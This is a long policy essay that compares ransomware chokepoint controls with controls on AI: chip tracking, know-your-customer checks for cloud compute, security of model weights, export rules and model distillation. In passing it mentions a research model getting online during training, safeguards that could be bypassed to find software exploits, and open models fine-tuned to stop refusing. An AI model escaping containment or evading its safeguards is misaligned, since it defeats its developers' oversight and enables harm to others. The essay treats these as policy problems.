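American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers can expose individual smugglers, but only if officials choose the right shipments in advance. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would instead require every exported advanced chip to have a way of verifying its location.

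The most ambitious way to check a chip's location uses timed signals, or pings. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slower reply proves little, since network traffic can cause delays. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

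*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares the options and concludes that a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most practical and robust, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would help investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. One is that chips change owners, so CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale.

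Location data could also overwhelm a small regulator. If a system tracked a million chips and wrongly flagged 1% of them, officials would have 10,000 false alarms. Many of those chips would be in the same buildings, so inspectors would need fewer than 10,000 visits, but they would still need more staff than BIS seems to have.

The industry has given mixed messages about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

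A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats checks on a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks. Location checks would have helped find Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips, but they couldn't have shown what customers were doing with the rest.

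No general tracking requirement is in force yet. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, and Congress is considering including it in the annual defence bill. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some form of check, which could be a ping system or only "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move chips beforehand.

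### Slowing China or speeding up substitution

The best evidence that the controls have slowed China is how little compute it has. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the total to almost 1.9 million, less than a tenth of what the four American companies had sold since 2022. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI compute.

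Chinese factories haven't filled the gap. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, while American officials estimated it could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that these chips often had defects and were spread across many developers, which made it hard to assemble enough of them for the largest training runs.

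China's capacity to make advanced chips is growing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month for a large expansion. Wafer capacity overstates the number of usable AI chips, because some chips are faulty and the rest still need specialised memory and packaging. The controls on chipmaking equipment therefore matter as much as the controls on chips for whether China can replace foreign chips with its own.

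The Chinese government also seems willing to accept a shortage while its own industry grows. It restricted H20 imports soon after Washington allowed them again, which would make little sense if it only wanted as much compute as possible. Tang and Tran argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but don't appear to have changed China's drive to replace American chips. This weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent on them, but it doesn't settle whether the controls caused that drive. The controls may have convinced China that it couldn't rely on American suppliers, in which case renewed sales could come too late to change its mind.

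The controls may have slowed China for several years while giving its chipmakers a protected market. If Chinese chips become good substitutes for Nvidia chips, the black-market premium on Nvidia chips should shrink even if enforcement stays tight. The November price surge suggests that Chinese chips aren't good substitutes yet.

The gap between the two countries' models is harder to interpret. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the strongest American ones, a small lag for companies with so much less compute. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because the gap might have been even smaller or closed without them. Chinese companies can also narrow the gap by renting chips abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

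## Customer checks by cloud providers

A company that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia and use them over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, found that American export controls did not restrict such rentals, and that cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting. They proposed that the United States borrow know-your-customer checks from banking. The checks would help enforce the export controls and show the government who was building the most powerful models, including American companies.

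Renting out a chip leaves a government with more control than selling it. Nobody can recall an exported chip, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A compute provider measures what each customer uses and can end a customer's access at any time. Egan and Heim therefore argued against a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they said would push these customers towards Chinese providers or others that the United States couldn't monitor. They preferred to monitor how much compute these customers used, and to require a licence before a company on the Commerce Department's restricted list could rent enough compute for a leading model.

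### How the scheme would work

Unlike an exchange, a compute provider would check only customers whose use approached a threshold, initially about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4. It would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and details of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it, then compare these with official registries. It would also ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. Ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models needed could each lead to a report to the government.

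Because a provider can't always know in advance how much a customer will use, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a steady training run would reach the threshold on day 90, the warnings would come on days 45 and 72, and a customer that hadn't passed the checks by day 90 would lose access. A provider would usually have even more notice, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team. Exchanges have much less time, since ransomware gangs often move a payment on within minutes or hours.

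Heim and colleagues propose that the provider keep checking after the run starts. For example, a developer might claim to be training several models, each too small to report. The provider could compare that claim with the chips' activity and, if they did not match, alert the regulator, slow the job down or suspend the account. The provider's records would also help investigators trace a harmful model to whoever trained it.

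### What a provider can observe

A provider can estimate the size of a job from its billing records, which show how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how long. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the rental time and the share of top speed that they typically achieve to estimate the total operations. This is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have run several. Counters on the chips can give a more precise figure. Size is the most dependable thing a provider knows about a job, because billing data is hard for customers to falsify.

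The type of job a customer is running is harder to establish. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy fairly constantly, with regular traffic patterns between them and little traffic to the internet. By contrast, a model that serves the public has to exchange data with its users all day. In six interviews with commercial providers, the researchers learned that companies often already collect this kind of information about chip use and traffic to make their services run better.

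Software can learn to use such data to tell jobs apart, at least in tests. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. A customer with something to hide could change how its job ran, though this would probably slow the job down.

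Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 jobs, of which ten are large training runs, and errs 5% of the time in both directions. It would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them false alarms. The provider could first exclude every customer that hadn't rented enough chips for such a run. If that left 20 customers, it would expect one mistake, which a phone call might resolve. Exchanges can't filter this way, because a deposit of ransom money can be the same size as anyone else's deposit.

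Confidential computing may eventually let customers prove more about their jobs. The hardware seals off their code and data but can certify particular facts about them. For example, a developer could show that it had left a certain dataset out of training. In 2024, however, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

### What a compute threshold covers

Legal thresholds for training compute differ by up to a factor of a thousand. President Biden's now-revoked 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶.

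During training, an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes around 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. The rents in the table are based on an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Training compute | Chip-days | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent | Where the law has used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
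| 10²³ FLOP | 2,900 | 32 | $140,000 | Biden's order, biological models |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 3,200 | $14 million | EU AI Act |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 32,000 | $140 million | Biden's order, other models; California's SB 53 |

Heim and colleagues put the largest of these runs at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies that each chip does about half as much useful work. No provider could overlook an order of either size. But 32 chips fit into four standard servers, and a university laboratory or a small company might rent them for ordinary work. With a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a provider would have to find a few dangerous customers among many harmless ones, much as a cryptocurrency exchange does.

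A high compute threshold leaves out smaller projects, including some dangerous ones. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that didn't need much compute had already raised concerns about biochemical weapons. Criminals can also fine-tune a model that somebody else trained. If fine-tuning took 1% of the compute used to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model, 32 chips could do it in 90 days. As training becomes more efficient, developers can also build equally capable models below a fixed threshold.

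The threshold can also flag customers that haven't trained a large model. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, so their total use may be two to four times what that run takes. A customer that has used 10²⁶ FLOP may have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A popular chatbot could use 10²⁶ FLOP just answering questions. To apply a threshold to training alone, the provider would have to ask the customer what it was doing or work it out from the chips' activity.

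### The law in December 2026

The first American plan for customer checks came in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities, partly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. President Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report foreigners who used American clouds to train very large AI models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify every foreign customer, however small.

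Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers probably have no general duty to report, since the bill would otherwise be largely unnecessary.

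Another bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would go further by letting BIS regulate a foreigner's use of controlled chips over a network where that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS's power over exports did not cover cloud computing services because BIS did not consider them exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Neither bill appears to have become law.

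In November 2026, BIS restricted rentals in another way, using its existing power over chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that rents significant amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign branches. An operator also needs a licence if it begins such rentals after the chips arrive. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one, or BIS may restrict their future chip supplies. To comply, data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Of the rules now in force, this one is closest to the 2023 proposal.

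The rule covers much smaller customers than a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (BIS's measure of chip capacity) at one data centre or across several that work together. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. Because the limit applies to capacity, a provider can check an order against it before the job starts.

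The rule still leaves gaps. It concerns data centres abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because nobody exported those chips. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A Chinese social media company could rent chips for recommendations and secretly train a language model on some of them. The provider would have to tell the two kinds of job apart without seeing the code.

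American and European companies that take undue risks face different laws. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report serious safety incidents, and the largest of them to publish safety plans.

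Both laws rely on developers to count their own compute, and neither requires cloud providers to check that count against their billing records. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train the largest models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

### Resellers, front companies and split jobs

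Resellers can hide their customers from a cloud provider, much as SUEX hid its customers from larger exchanges by trading through accounts there. A provider that rents 5,000 chips to a reseller may see only one customer, even if the reseller divides them among ten companies. The BIS rule covers indirect access, and Egan and Heim propose that providers look into subletting, but both approaches depend largely on the reseller's honesty. The cloud company may also be the problem, as American officials suspect of Megaspeed.

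Ownership checks work if a Chinese company openly owns the customer, but if the company pays someone in Singapore to own the business on paper, the documents will look fine. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement that companies disclose their real owners, due to start in 2024, would help, but FinCEN exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025.

Still, large compute customers are few enough for a provider or government to investigate each in depth. The launderers behind AudiA6 could spread money over thousands of accounts because each account only needed to look like an ordinary person's. A company with no products and hardly any staff that suddenly rents $14 million of compute would stand out much more.

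Customers can also split a job to stay below a threshold. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people began making several smaller deposits, a practice called structuring that is now a crime in the United States. Splitting cash doesn't reduce its value, but chips spread across ten data centres are less useful for training than the same chips in one, because they need fast connections to work together.

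A developer could get around this by moving a partly trained model from one provider to the next. For example, ten providers could each supply 32,000 chips for nine days, and each would record only 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers also measure how much compute a customer uses per second. A customer who rents 32,000 chips at once would stand out even if the rental lasted only nine days. Renting 3,200 chips would attract less attention, but the run would take 900 days, and the model might be out of date before it was finished.

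Providers could catch more jobs split across companies by comparing customer lists, though American competition law may limit what they can share. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

Some providers will remain outside any American scheme. In 2023 Egan and Heim cited estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with enough power for a large training run. American technology companies owned most of these centres, but only a minority of the centres had the necessary AI chips. A company that wants to ignore the rules will find it harder to start a large cloud business than a cryptocurrency exchange, because a cloud business needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The United States can threaten such a company's chip supply, as it now does,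 but this has little effect on a Chinese data centre that runs on smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

### Cost and privacy

Industry resisted the broad version of the plan, which would have verified all foreign cloud customers. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of executives that advises the White House, examined the idea in 2023. Heim and colleagues summarise criticism that it would do little against cyber threats, raise privacy problems and make American providers less competitive. The first complaint is plausible, since a hacker who needs one cheap server can sign up with a stolen identity, as launderers do at exchanges.

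They reply that providers should check only customers with very large jobs. This removes most of the burden but misses the hackers the 2021 order was meant to stop, because a ransomware gang's server would never come near the threshold.

American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Checks on large compute customers should cost far less because there are so few such customers. A thorough investigation that costs $50,000 would add 0.04% to the price of a $140 million training run. It would add more than a third to the price of a $140,000 job, and honest laboratories and small companies would bear most of that cost.

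A European company or public body might also avoid American cloud providers if the US government could learn what it was renting, and developers who value secrecy might move to countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim want allies to adopt similar checks and eventually set up an international body like the Financial Action Task Force. Countries have applied that task force's cryptocurrency standards unevenly. Common rules for compute would have stronger backing, as long as the United States could withhold chips from countries that ignored them.

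The civil-liberties objection is that records collected for one purpose may later be used for another. Heim and colleagues recognise the danger of misuse and government overreach, but reply that providers would mostly use data they already hold, and that the customers concerned are a few large companies, which privacy law generally protects less than it protects individuals. This is a good answer at 10²⁶ FLOP but less convincing at 10²³, where customers would include researchers and small groups. Even for large companies, the proposed checks would collect the home addresses and birth dates of key personnel and owners.

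Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out compute and also build AI models, so a customer with trade secrets to protect may not want them to study its training runs more closely or share the results. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep detailed records to themselves unless a regulator or court needs them.

These checks require a regulator that providers take seriously. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 fine on the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the compute scheme, and noted for comparison that FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council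 wrote the November 2026 rule. The bureau will have to enforce it, though it already struggles to process chip licences.

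## Controlling model weights and access to models

Checks on cloud customers can stop a training run, but they do nothing about a model that already exists. Thieves can still steal its weights, the developer can publish them, and competitors can copy some of its abilities through distillation.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Copying model weights costs almost nothing, leaves the original in place and can't be undone. Police who find a stolen copy can delete it, but they can't tell whether the thief made others. A ransom paid in bitcoin, by contrast, leaves the victim's wallet, and an exchange can still freeze it on arrival. A smuggled chip can be in only one data centre at a time.

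A control on weights therefore has to work almost every time. If a payment control stops 90% of ransoms, gangs lose about 90% of their income. But if a developer's security stops 90% of attempts to steal its weights, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds and gives the thief the whole model.

The closest parallel to model weights in ransomware is stolen data. A victim can't recall files that a gang has posted on its leak site, and taking down the site doesn't remove copies that others have downloaded. A victim who pays gets only a promise that the gang will delete the data, and LockBit didn't routinely delete it.

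Publishing a patient's records harms her even if nobody uses them, but model weights do harm only when someone runs them, which takes hardware. Weights also lose value as better models come out. A thief might also keep them secret. A state that stole the best American model would give up much of its advantage by publishing it, so criminals might gain nothing from the theft.

### Securing weights against theft

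In 2024, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
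| 4 | Leading state hackers in a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable state hackers in a top-priority operation |

Level 3 should keep out a ransomware gang, but keeping out a hostile state that badly wants a particular model requires level 5. RAND thought that protection against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over the following years.

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people have to approve access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data slows any attempt to copy them. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It made this change after a research model got online, but the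 isolation should also make theft harder. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

The limit on outgoing data works because the files are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in under five hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than 18 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

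Security still matters after one theft because it can keep other thieves from getting the same model if the first thief doesn't publish it, and because it protects the next model. But it can keep a given level of ability from the public only until open-weight models reach that level. If they are six months behind the secured model, even perfect security delays public access by only about six months.

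### The export rule that nobody enforced

The diffusion rule of January 2025, which capped chip sales by country, also created an export control on model weights. According to BIS, this control covered only certain advanced closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private), with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. A company would have needed permission to send such weights abroad, for instance to a foreign data centre that served local customers.

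The Trump administration decided not to enforce the diffusion rule, but did not repeal it. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect. BIS removed the category for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The control was in effect for 22 months without being enforced, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

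An export rule governs where law-abiding companies keep a model's weights, so it can reduce the number of places where a thief might find them. It also lets a government punish a company that passes them on. But it adds little against a hacker, who is already breaking the law by stealing them. Once the weights are freely available online, a licence requirement does not stop anyone willing to ignore it.

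### Models that anyone can download

Criminals often don't need to steal a model, because developers publish the weights of capable ones. The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company had done so in late October 2026. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, presenting it as an American alternative to Chinese models. In *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, passed 85% at ten times the cost. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

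People who download a model can run it where the developer can't see what they do, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. A limit on releases therefore has to apply before a model is published, for example by requiring safety tests or a delay. A limit adopted later can affect only future models. It also binds only developers in the country that adopts it. An American limit could have delayed Ergo, but Mistral and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, could still have released their models.

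American politicians are currently more worried about who makes open models than about whether they should exist. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies like Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called using them a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

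Such a ban could work on companies that want federal contracts, much as sanctions work on hosting companies' legitimate suppliers. It could reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but it wouldn't stop a hacker from downloading the models, and an equally capable American open model would be just as useful to him. The ban would also hurt lawful users. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

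### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation can spread a closed model's abilities even if its weights stay secure. Answers that include the model's written reasoning are especially useful for this.

In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to do this, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, through millions of requests since late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

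One allegation suggests how quickly abilities can spread. The agencies claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released widely only in June. If so, Moonshot obtained the data within about three months of that release. Some of what Kimi K3 learned from it may now be in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download.

The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, which is much harder to establish. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

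The number of tokens doesn't settle it either. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so five billion tokens would be only about 0.03% of the total. But a model can learn far more from a good answer to a hard problem than from the same amount of ordinary web text, particularly late in training, when developers work on reasoning and coding.

Some details in the advisory are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and got the period slightly wrong. The models they list for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published, so Moonshot could use it without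 an OpenAI account. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li added that the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they accuse the companies of evading restrictions and breaking the American developers' terms of use.

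In November, Reuters cited an unnamed American official in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* as saying that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Their view seems more plausible, since a company that collects good answers from US models still has to design its own model and find the chips to train it.

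Distillation is cheap, though. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $100,000, while renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. Ordinary prices therefore won't stop a large company from distilling a model, so developers have to identify the customer or limit how much each customer can extract.

### Nineteen days without Fable

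In June 2026, the US government tried to control access to closed models directly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards, then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit those flaws.

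Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. It called the order a "misunderstanding" and complained that the government hadn't specified its security concerns, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

Two weeks later, the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users of its own new model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

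No government could have withdrawn a model worldwide in a day if its weights had been published. But the order also cut off every lawful customer, because Anthropic had no quick way to sort users by nationality. Access controls based on nationality need identity checks in place before an emergency.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. American export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers without seeing the weights, so access resembles the cloud services that BIS hasn't treated as exports. The government might reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where showing a foreigner in the United States a program's executable version doesn't count as an export, even though programmers can sometimes work out the source code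 from it.

Distillation is now a practical risk. Congress could settle whether BIS can control remote access by clearly giving it that power. A customer with employees in Canada has sued over the June order. The law is clearest about model weights, since handing them over would probably count as releasing technology, but BIS abolished its specific control on weights in November.

### Account checks and resold access

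American developers try to keep users in China from opening accounts. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes barriers including blocks on Chinese internet addresses, phone verification, credit-card requirements and live biometric identity checks. It also describes a supply chain of businesses that get paying customers in China past these barriers.

Resellers known as "transfer stations" pass customers' requests through other accounts. Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI. If a provider blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. Many of the resellers' customers just want to use a good model, so distillers and hackers can buy from a market sustained by ordinary demand. Ransomware gangs have the same advantage when they hire launderers who mostly serve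 other criminals.

Still, account checks resemble controls on ransom payments more than weight security does, because a customer has to get past them repeatedly. A provider that misses a suspicious account at first can close it later. If the provider closes each distilling account after ten million tokens, a company that wants five billion tokens needs 500 accounts. If the provider closes them after one million, the company needs 5,000. A well-organised operation could get that many, since the AudiA6 launderers had identity records for more than 6,000 people, but each improvement in detection makes distillation more expensive.

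Model providers also know more about their customers' activities than exchanges do, because they can read the requests. An exchange can see where coins came from but has to guess what the customer is doing. A provider can also refuse a single request without closing the account. Finding harmful requests reduces ordinary customers' privacy, however, because the provider has to examine their requests too.

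The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company would generate. They also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information, since a distiller may spread its requests across all of them. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data are less useful. A wrongly suspected customer could get worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal. The agencies say some Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect such measures.

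Account checks should work better against hackers than against distillers. Closing a hacker's account can interrupt an attack that still relies on the model for guidance, but a distiller whose account is closed keeps every answer it has already collected.

### Where attackers get their models

Cybercriminals, including ransomware gangs, now need access to models for AI-driven attacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which software sends requests to a model. The hacking tools were originally built to test organisations' defences. The most prominent,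 Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

The NCSC's warning covers cyberattacks in general, so it doesn't show how much ransomware now involves AI. Martin also doesn't say what share of attackers use open models and what share use resold access. The split matters because account checks can affect only the resellers' customers. If checks become stricter, attackers can switch to an open model that no provider monitors.

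How much attackers lose by switching to open-weight models depends on the task. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, within about two months of the leading closed models it was compared with. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Account checks may therefore still keep some attackers from using the best tools for discovering new flaws. These checks matter less for the attacks the NCSC described, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness.

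A provider could easily mistake attackers' move to other models for success in stopping them. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that Anthropic can see misuse of only its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. If they do, Anthropic will record less misuse even if the number of attacks hasn't changed.

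Attackers who switch to open models still have to get into a network. Defenders can easily detect the current tools, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. The NCSC believes that established security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, whichever model the attackers use.

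## Testing the comparison premise by premise

The argument from analogy runs as follows. Governments acted on the few points that ransom money and criminal servers depend on, and criminals' income fell. Advanced AI also depends on a few points that governments can control, so controls there should reduce its dangers to a similar degree.

The ransomware case is weaker evidence for chokepoint controls than the argument suggests. Payments fell by about a third in 2024, but claimed attacks kept rising, and nobody has separated the effect of government action from that of better defences. Even if the analogy were perfect, we could therefore expect only a modest and uncertain result from AI controls. If the analogy is poor, AI controls could still work, perhaps better than the ransomware controls did.

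The conclusion follows only if five things are true of AI as well as ransomware. The target must keep returning to the chokepoint, substitutes for it must be slow to arrive, and a willing government must be able to reach whoever controls it. Partial success must be worth having, and the target must care about profit.

### Returning to the chokepoint

A ransomware gang has to get each ransom past the controls, but an AI developer may need to evade them only once, to train a model. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of only a few chips can then run it.

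If a control blocks a third of all attempts, a gang that would have collected 100 equal ransoms loses about 33 of them, but a developer who needs only one training run has a two-in-three chance of losing nothing.

But the leading AI companies need compute continuously. Most of their compute spending goes on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). They also need chips every day to serve customers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from a few cloud companies, so losing access would hurt them immediately. In this respect, they depend on access to compute even more than a ransomware gang depends on its next ransom.

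Someone who wants to train just one model has more choice. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at that time, a 90-day training run on 32,000 of them would have occupied 0.2% of the total.

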